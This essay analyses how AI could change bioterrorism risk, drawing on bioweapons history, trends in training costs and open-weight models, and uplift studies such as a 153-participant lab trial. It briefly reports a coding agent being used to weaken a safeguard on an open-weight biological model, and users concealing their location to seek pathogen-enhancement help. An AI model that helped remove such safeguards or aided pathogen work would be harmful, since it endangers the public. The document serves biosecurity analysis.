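The Soviet Union had by far the largest biological weapons programme. According to Cross and Carus, it employed tens of thousands of people, lasted more than six decades and probably produced effective munitions. A state could give its scientists money, permanent institutions and time to learn from failure, and it could hide them. American intelligence grossly underestimated the programme, and a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. But in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy also harms covert programmes,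 because their scientists cannot share knowledge freely. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 Soviet citizens. It remains unclear whether the Soviet armed forces ever worked out how they would use such weapons in battle.

Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed effective weapons. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread agents on a large scale.

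Aum Shinrikyo was rich for a terrorist group, with thousands of followers and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its members spent years working on botulinum toxin and anthrax, but their releases are not known to have killed anyone. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor understanding of the bacterium. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members, also faulted the cult's strict hierarchy, which made it easy to start and fund programmes but distorted how members developed and judged them. Aum does support the RAND point about tolerance of failure, since the cult failed repeatedly over several years and the police did not stop it.

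The 2001 anthrax letters required far fewer resources. Someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, and that he acted alone. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins needed few resources of his own because the army had already provided the training and the laboratory. The toll was small for an expert attacker, partly because anthrax does not spread between people. Some of the letters also named the disease, so the sender may have wanted to cause fear more than deaths.

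Skill and a working laboratory explain these outcomes better than money alone. Aum had plenty of money and failed, while the sender of the letters needed little. The letters also show that a person whom defenders train and trust can use the defenders' advantage against them.

### Tacit knowledge

Two cooks can follow the same recipe and get different results because one has the tacit knowledge to see that the sauce is about to split. Laboratory workers similarly learn to recognise when something looks wrong and what to try next, usually by working beside someone who already knows. Teams also have tacit knowledge, such as who is good at what and which results to trust, and they can lose it when members leave.

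Kathleen Vogel, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others have argued that biological weapons are much harder to build than published science suggests, because the work requires tacit knowledge and institutions that preserve it. The small state programmes support their view, because many had government money and legal protection and still produced nothing effective. Cross and Carus quote a Cambridge researcher who thinks that AI could help with design but that any design would still need repeated real-world testing. The researcher calls the move from computer to laboratory "a significant pinch point". Grey and Segerie cite the biologist Kevin Esvelt's estimate that in 2022 only about 30,000 people in the world had the skills to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus.

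GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* names three barriers that currently make a successful attack by one person very unlikely. The attacker has to know which virus could cause an epidemic, have the laboratory skill to make it, and plan and carry out the operation without being stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that each barrier independently stops nine in ten would-be attackers, so that one in a thousand gets past all three. If AI teaching weakened the laboratory barrier so that it stopped only half, one in 200 would get through. The risk would be five times as high, even with the other two barriers unchanged.

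Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in 2025 that people exaggerate the protection that tacit knowledge gives. Their argument deserves to be taken seriously, since some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down, and an adviser who can discuss a failed experiment may be able to put it into words. Automation can also replace some manual skill. Grey and Segerie mention "cloud laboratories", where robots run experiments that customers order remotely.

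The historical evidence also cannot separate a lack of tacit knowledge from other causes of failure. Aum had a trained virologist and still failed, perhaps because it was badly run. Some state programmes may have stayed small because their governments lost interest. The argument that tacit knowledge is the main barrier is strongest for groups that start with no laboratory experience, and weak for people who have spent years in a good laboratory. It is still unclear how much of the skill an AI model can teach beginners through words and images, but researchers can measure this in controlled trials.

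### Whether anyone would want to use them

The number of state biological weapons programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, and biology has advanced enormously since then. In April 2025 the US government listed only Russia and North Korea as having offensive programmes, and raised concerns about Iran and China. This decline is Cross and Carus's best evidence against the view, held by some analysts, that better biotechnology will tempt states to build biological weapons and lead their rivals to follow. They call that view technological determinism, the belief that people adopt a technology because it exists, whatever their politics, budgets or needs.

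Cross and Carus think states lost interest in biological weapons because the weapons have little military value. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only known large-scale use. Britain, France and the United States gave up their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Several programmes had begun because influential scientists lobbied for them, with only a vague idea of how an army would use the results. Most programmes since 1945 have belonged to intelligence and security services and have focused on assassination, which does not require a contagious agent. Cross and Carus therefore give the moral taboo less credit than other scholars do, and argue that countries willingly sign treaties against weapons they consider useless.

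But Cross and Carus may have counted too few programmes. They concede that intelligence on biological weapons has often been wrong and that small secret programmes are almost impossible to detect, so some of the decline could reflect better concealment. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) treats a revival of state programmes as a significant risk of the biotechnology revolution. A reading list from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) includes a warning from Robert Kadlec, a former American health official, that governments should treat the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state-linked research as a security problem.

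States have a further reason to avoid contagious weapons. Contagion gives attackers their largest advantage, but it also makes a weapon useless to anyone with a population to protect, because a pandemic would reach their own people. Cross and Carus think COVID-19 made this danger more obvious, and that releasing such an agent is in no state's interest.

This restraint would weaken if attackers could build a weapon that harmed only their chosen targets. Mauroni and Cross collect Chinese military writings, published between 2005 and 2020, that discuss agents aimed at particular individuals or ethnic groups. These writings show an interest in selective weapons, which is far from an ability to make them. Mauroni and Cross note that there is little reliable public information about an offensive Chinese programme and that the US government has stopped short of alleging one. They are more worried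 about limited attacks during a regional war, such as an invasion of Taiwan. They doubt that threats of retaliation would deter a nuclear power from such attacks, or that American defences are strong enough to make the attacks pointless.

Rules for AI would probably do little to stop states from developing biological weapons. The NTI, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, thinks that controls on materials or knowledge will struggle to stop governments, because they have money and legitimate laboratories. It concentrates on making the weapons less attractive to them.

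Cross and Carus accept that fear of infection does not restrain a group that wants everyone to die, and they expect only apocalyptic groups to seek harm on the scale of a pandemic. They add that exhaustive searches have found no such groups today. This is reassuring about organisations large enough to attract attention, but much less so about individuals and small groups. Even Aum, with its thousands of members, kept its biological programme largely hidden until after the subway attack. According to Axios, AI widens the range of people who might be able to make a biological weapon, from lone individuals to groups with state backing, although the researcher who led RAND's August 2026 report thinks that most of the dangerous thresholds still lie ahead.

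There is little direct evidence that people intend to cause harm. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These users may have been planning harm, but legitimate scientists also study enhanced pathogens, and people sometimes hide their location to use a service that is unavailable where they live.

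Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional weapons. Cross and Carus similarly want governments to focus on likelier uses, such as assassination, sabotage and attacks on an enemy's economy. They are probably right about which attacks are likelier, but the size of the harm matters too. If an attack that would kill ten million people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, far more than assassinations with toxins have ever caused. That probability is invented, and the dispute is largely about whether the true one is anywhere near it.

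### What AI could take away from defenders

AI threatens the defenders' advantage in knowledge more than their other advantages. A capable model can explain a method, help plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. It could also make secrecy less of a handicap. Aum could not ask outside experts for help without risking exposure, whereas a group running an open-weight model on its own computers could ask as many questions as it liked without anyone seeing them.

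AI does less to reduce the defenders' lead in money and materials, because a model does not supply a laboratory, controlled materials or practical skill. If, in the worked case, AI advice raised the success rate of each attempt from 10 to 50 per cent, the attacker would need an average of two attempts instead of ten. The total bill would fall only from $6 million to $5.2 million, because most of the money goes on premises, equipment and salaries. The chance of succeeding before being caught would change much more, rising from 36 to 83 per cent if each failure carried a 20 per cent risk of arrest. Looking only at the cost of an attack would therefore miss most of AI's effect.

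Attackers like Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, premises and the will to kill but too little skill, would gain the most from capable AI models. State programmes would gain less because they already employ experts, and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was probably an expert too.

Defenders can use AI too, but equal help for both sides would not be enough. Moulange gives the example of protein design, which can improve vaccines and pathogens about equally. The vaccine would still need factories and clinics, whereas the pathogen would spread by itself. Moulange therefore wants developers of countermeasures to get newer and more capable AI models before everyone else.

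## How fast the ability to build capable AI models spreads

The best AI models now cost more to build than ever, but models that match those of a year or two ago are cheap or even free, which puts them within reach of a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Both trends arise because developers get more performance each year from every dollar they spend on computing. Rich developers can use this gain to build models better than any before, and small developers can use it to match older models for less money.

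### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead.

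Their model treats training as two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into arithmetic operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here, i is the money spent on computing, fₕ gives the number of operations it buys, and fₐ gives the performance those operations produce. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed to pass a standard image-recognition test about every nine months. Together, these rates imply that the cost of passing the test would fall 160-fold in four years. It actually fell about 200-fold between 2017 and 2021, from over $1,000 to $5.

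Suppose a dollar buys three times as much effective compute for language models each year, where effective compute means the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 billion/3ᵗ after t years, so a developer with $100 million could afford it after 2.1 years, and one with $5 million after 4.8 years.

Over the same five years, the effective compute of a company that kept spending $1 billion per run would grow 243-fold. In practice the leaders spend more each year. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that companies put the whole gain in efficiency into building smarter models because a more intelligent system is worth so much. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reports in its digest *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in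 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums cover all its computing, not single training runs. If a company's spending quadruples each year while efficiency triples, its effective compute grows twelvefold each year.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most, and to spread from there. In the meantime, those developers could use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in every field. In biotechnology, for example, they think attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models.

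The leaders' advantage also shrinks wherever performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better version would be of little use. Laboratory advice may have a ceiling too. Once a model can tell a beginner everything a good virologist could, later models may add little to the danger, and the access effect alone determines how many people can get that help.

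Three MIT researchers go further and argue that even constantly growing budgets will stop buying a large lead. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's brief *AI* (2026) describes their comparison between a developer who always spends $1,000 and one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Their result depends on diminishing returns. In a simplified version, the avoidable part of a model's error is proportional to C^−0.154, where C is effective compute and the exponent is a typical published value, and efficiency gains alone multiply C by four each year. If both developers start level, the gap between their errors widens for about three years and then narrows, falling to less than half its peak after ten years. But a small difference in error can still decide a direct contest, and abilities sometimes appear abruptly as error falls.

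### How quickly training costs are falling

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. Most estimate only the software part, which is how much less computing the same result needs each year as algorithms and data improve. Tadepalli (2026) made the newest estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by pooling four earlier measurements into a central figure of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculated 2.1 times a year for 2012 to 2023, whereas earlier work on the same period had found 2.8. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of successive years from 2019 to 2025, and measured 1.57 times a year.

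Studies of leading models give much higher figures. Epoch AI derives a rate of about six from its index of model capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of nine, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

The table below combines each software rate with a hardware gain of 1.4 times a year, or a doubling every two years.

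| Estimate | Software gain per year | Cost of a $1 billion run after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | $19 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | $4.3 million |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | $1.8 million |
| Epoch AI, capability index | 6 times | $23,000 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 times | $3,000 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | $1,800 |

Gundlach and colleagues' figure thus implies a total gain of almost exactly three times a year, which is lower than most of the other figures imply. The last three figures are hard to believe. Epoch AI itself points out that, at ten times a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ a millionfold in efficiency. Their designs are far too similar to explain that.

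Better data is probably part of the explanation. Patel and Han found that improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 cut the computing needed about 12-fold, while improvements in the models themselves cut it only 3.7-fold. Good data can be expensive, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies spend billions of dollars on it. Some of the apparent fall in cost is therefore a shift in spending from computing to data. Developers who follow later avoid the cost of producing the data if it has been published, as the datasets Patel and Han used had been.

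The amount of computing that better algorithms save also depends on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical computing budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that all the improvements they studied had together produced a gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012, compared with under 100-fold for very small models. Epoch AI thinks the argument has merit but objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

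If Gundlach and colleagues are right, hobbyists have gained much less from better algorithms than large companies have. But a group with a few million dollars can train models at a scale where the large gains apply. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier when it came out, took 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Josephson, or $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so a newcomer would pay considerably more. Epoch AI estimates that training a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 300 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used in their calculation.

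The fall in costs could slow for several reasons:

- **Limits on computing.** If the biggest improvements pay off only in ever larger training runs, a shortage of chips, electricity or money would also slow progress in algorithms.
- **Limits on data.** Developers can filter a fixed stock of web text only so well. Patel and Han did not test how far artificial text can extend it. A commentator introducing the essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* expects a slowdown around 2028 to 2031, when data run out and chipmakers have to build new plants.
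- **Secrecy.** Google published the transformer in 2017, but leading companies now keep most of their methods to themselves, so followers have to rediscover them.

Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the work of AI research. In Tadepalli's simulations, the process became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of cases, although Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for almost half of the uncertainty in the result.

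### What an expert scientific adviser would cost

The November 2025 essay that compares AI with cryptography estimates the cost of training a model with one dangerous capability, giving expert scientific advice. It assumes that the training takes 10³⁵ operations, a figure from a 2023 study by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. It predicts that a leading company could afford this by the early 2030s and that the cost would probably fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade.

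The 10³⁵ figure comes from a test of imitation. If no judge can tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must be about as good at the skills that writing them requires. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its excess error is how far those probabilities fall short of the best possible ones. The larger the excess error, the more evidence each word gives the judge about who wrote the text. Roughly:

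words the judge needs = evidence required / excess error per word

Suppose the judge wants odds of nine to one, or 2.2 units of evidence. With an excess error of 0.01 per word, the judge needs 220 words. With an excess error of 0.0001, the judge needs 22,000 words, which is longer than most papers. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computing used to train it, give the number of training operations needed to make the error small enough.

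This method is extremely sensitive to its assumptions. If excess error is proportional to C^−0.154, where C is the amount of computing, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/0.154), or about 3 million, times as much computing. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, it takes over 50 billion times as much. Requiring the model to pass for a scientist over ten pages instead of one would therefore multiply the estimate by at least a million. Epoch AI's researchers say that the outputs of their *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a similar forecasting tool, are illustrative and do not represent their overall views.

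The essay's predicted prices don't follow from its inputs either. It assumes a chip that costs $5,000, and it caps future gains at about 250-fold for hardware and 10,000-fold for algorithms. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for five years would complete about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Reaching 10³⁵ would take over 600 billion chips and cost about $3,200 trillion. Dividing that by the maximum combined gain of 2.5 million leaves $1.3 billion, over a hundred times the essay's prediction.

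On these inputs, a small group could never afford to build a model that gives expert advice. But 10³⁵ operations is almost certainly far too high, and the essay treats it as an upper bound. Human scientists learn to write papers without reading billions of them, so there must be far more efficient ways to learn. An attacker would also need help with only one branch of biology, not a model that can imitate experts in every science. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 200 million times fewer than 10³⁵. That year, Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out dangerous biological uplift from Claude Opus 4.

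A sounder calculation would start with the actual training cost of a model that researchers have tested for how much it helps beginners, then apply a range of rates at which that cost might fall. Suppose the model cost $500 million to train. A developer with $5 million could match it after 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, or after 2.2 years if it falls eightfold. The essay may therefore be right that expert advice will become cheap, and its dates could be too late, but the 10³⁵ figure does little to support either conclusion.

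### Other ways to get a model

Few attackers would need to wait for training to become cheap, since they could use a model that someone else had built. One way to get such a model is to steal it. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

Falling training costs make theft more likely by increasing the number of targets. Suppose that each developer of a dangerous model has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one developer loses its weights that year is about 10 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with fifty. The true increase could be greater, because start-ups are likely to have weaker security than the largest companies.

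Another way is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance and took 3 per cent as much computing to train. Distillation also lowers the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It estimates that better algorithms alone lower the price about threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that share to distillation.

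A distilled model may not gain all the abilities of the model it was trained to copy. The British and American governments' testing institutes found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was far behind the leading American models at attacking software, even though it led the open-weight field. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If a provider's safeguards block dangerous answers, the data used to train a distilled model should contain few of them. Providers can also refuse service to customers who seem to be copying a model.

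Downloading an open-weight model is the simplest way to get a capable model. It takes no skill in training models, but the user still has to pay for computing. This cost matters more than it used to because many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, so the quality of an answer depends partly on how much computing the user can afford.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

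Researchers measure the lag by looking for the date when the best private models first reached the level of a given open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method adapted from educational testing to score each model's ability across many tests, then compares the result with the past scores of leading American models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier as about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and, using its own method, found a longer lag of about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber skills in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months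 for earlier models. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests that have public questions with tests that have secret ones.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
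| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on secret tests suggests that some developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material similar to the public questions. A realistic estimate of the lag in general ability is therefore four to ten months. None of these studies measures biology separately, although CAISI's evaluation includes some doctoral-level biology problems. The lag for open-weight models could therefore be longer or shorter in laboratory advice than in programming.

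Capable models reach home computers a little later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier. According to a copy of the study on Longterm Wiki, the card cost under $2,500 and the lag was 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. A group that rents computers in a data centre can run larger models and avoid this extra delay.

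These lags are much shorter than the years a small developer would have to wait for training costs to fall. They also make the adaptation buffer short, unless companies withhold the weights of models with dangerous abilities. The lags depend on decisions by a few companies, most of them Chinese, and those decisions can change. In 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service, although it had released the weights of earlier Qwen models. Meta, which used to publish the weights of its Llama models, did not release those of Muse Spark. If the other leading developers also withheld their weights, the lags could grow quickly.

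Cheaper training makes it harder to rely on developers to keep capable models private. If only three companies can build a given model, they can all keep it private by agreement or under regulation. This is harder with fifty companies, because only one has to publish its weights for everyone to have access. Safeguards on published models also vary. CAISI found that one leading open-weight model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

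### Biological models and the cost of data

Small teams can already build biological AI models. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (GovAI, 2026), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices. On modern hardware it might cost as little as $50,000. That would be a 20-fold fall in five years, or about 1.8-fold a year, from better hardware running the same algorithms.

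A small team can build a capable biological model. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. The computing used to train leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year, so these models are becoming more expensive to train. Even so, a law that covers only models above a high threshold of training compute could miss most biological models. Over 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before release, but Righetti and colleagues report that developers ran such tests for fewer than 2.5 per cent of models.

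AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists worked out in laboratories over several decades. Producing this data cost about $12 billion in total, 12,000 times the estimated cost of training the model. On these figures, the cost of computing is hardly a barrier, and the scarce resource is experimental data.

However, neither Google DeepMind nor the students at MIT had to pay the $12 billion. Research funders had already paid it, and anyone can download the archive. The sum shows how hard it would be to create another dataset like it, but says nothing about the cost of copying a model whose data are public. Whether data limit a dangerous use therefore depends on which of these situations applies:

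1. **The data are public.** A new developer needs only computing and skill, both of which are becoming cheaper.
2. **The data exist, but their owners restrict access.** A developer would have to qualify for access or steal them. Controls on data aim to keep the most dangerous datasets in this category.
3. **Nobody has collected the data.** A developer would need a laboratory and years of experiments. For an attacker, that brings back the costs and the risk of discovery that AI was supposed to reduce.

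Righetti and colleagues think that data may be a strong bottleneck but that this remains uncertain. They expect the answer to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict. They quote John Halstead's warning that a model trained with little data and computing power might still help significantly with some narrow, harmful task. The large general models that get the most attention would be poor evidence about such a model.

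The protection that scarce data give can also disappear. Drug companies and research funders are paying for large new biological datasets because they could lead to better medicines. Once someone publishes a dataset, it moves permanently into the first category. General-purpose models can also help assemble information scattered across published papers. A lack of data is probably the main limit on developing harmful abilities that no existing model has, but it is much less of an obstacle to reproducing abilities that published models already have.

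### Coding agents as model builders

Building a biological AI model is largely software engineering. Someone has to prepare the data, write the training program, rent and set up the computers, fix errors and check the results. A coding agent is a language model that can write programs, run them, read the error messages and try again, so it can do much of this work for a person who can describe the goal but cannot write the program.

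The agents are improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that models complete half the time. According to Tadepalli, that time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The three students who built Boltz-1 spent at most 12 person-months on it, or about 2,000 working hours. If an agent could handle 16-hour tasks today, it would need seven more doublings, or about two and a half years at the recent pace, to manage a 2,000-hour project on its own.

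That estimate could be too slow, because a person can divide a project into short tasks and give them to an agent one at a time. It could also be too fast, because METR's tasks have clear goals, whereas research requires deciding what to try next. An agent that succeeds half the time also still needs someone to notice its failures. In an experiment by Righetti and colleagues, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard on an open-weight biological model in one weekend, although the researchers judge that the altered model adds little to the present danger.

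Developers who use agents still need some expertise. A program can run without errors and still produce a model that makes bad predictions about living things. A developer can check some predictions against published measurements, but new designs need laboratory tests. People without laboratory skills could therefore build a biological model and be unable to tell whether its designs work.

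## How much AI helps an attacker

Uplift is the gain from having AI in addition to other resources such as web search. Researchers report it either as a ratio or as a difference. If 5 per cent of beginners complete a task with the internet and 15 per cent complete it with AI as well, the ratio is 3 and the difference is ten percentage points. Both numbers matter, because tripling a success rate from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 would hardly help any single attacker but could matter if a great many people tried.

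Evidence about how much AI helps an attacker comes from written tests, exercises in which people plan an attack on paper, laboratory trials with a control group, red-teaming (experts trying to get dangerous help from a model) and records of real users' requests. These methods have given very different answers, largely because each covers a different part of what an attacker would have to do.

### Test scores

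In 2025 Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions, many with a picture, about experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored about 22 per cent on average. OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44 per cent, and METR (2026) reports that it outperformed 94 per cent of the experts.

Low scores on biology tests used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than a virologist could hardly replace one. METR points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer rule out a danger. But high scores do not show that a model is dangerous, because the tests leave out most of the work of making a weapon. The questions are written by experts, who know the right terms and which details matter, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. An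 attacker also has to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, do the work by hand and avoid attention for months.

Small errors also add up over a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all go right, and a model gives good advice on each step 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all 20 pieces of advice are good is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. That chance rises to 36 per cent if the model is 95 per cent accurate, and to 82 per cent if it is 99 per cent accurate. Real users can notice a mistake and try again, so these figures understate their chances. Still, a model could do well on a test and be of little practical use, and a modest improvement in accuracy could quickly make it much more useful.

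Beginners do much better on computer-based biology tasks when they have a model to help. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study with eight sets of such tasks, in which beginners using language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of this study by Zhang and colleagues, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so most answers were still wrong. (The ratio of those two averages is 3.4. The higher published figure comes from a statistical model.)

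### Plans on paper

A planning exercise tests whether people can put information together. Some participants have only the internet, others also have a language model, and experts score their plans. In the RAND exercise that Mouton and colleagues reported in 2024, 15 small teams planned a biological attack, and the teams with a model did not produce significantly better plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, gives the P value as 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 64 per cent of the time.

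OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic also found no significant uplift when it tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in 2024.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the early research and found much of it speculative, or limited by methods that were immature and not fully disclosed. They concluded that the language models and biological AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. They also asked for a clear account of how a model would lead to harm and a sound way to test it. That request remains more useful than their conclusion about risk, which applied only to models that are now more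 than two years old.

The results of planning exercises had changed by the spring of 2025. In Anthropic's trial, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the Opus 4 trial among the tests that led the company to release that model with stricter safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI added biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a beginner cause severe harm. Both decisions were precautions, so they are weak evidence that either model could have helped someone make a weapon.

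Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model, Beam, or the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not significant, and one unusual participant had a large effect on the averages. Reflection concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. But the trial had no group working without a model, so it can only show which of the two helps more, not whether either is better than a search engine. The comparison with Kimi K3 does suit the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people can already download.

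### The laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were very short. The non-profit Active Site ran this trial for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject.

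All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, online textbooks and videos, but language models were blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

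The tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that laboratories use to deliver genes. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants also had to measure liquids accurately and quantify RNA. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers registered their main measure of success in advance.

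That measure was completing all three core tasks, and very few people in either group managed it:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast by outside experts and forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
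| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The main result is very uncertain because only nine participants finished. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

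Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. On the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, though its higher success rate was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group. They then pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered beforehand.

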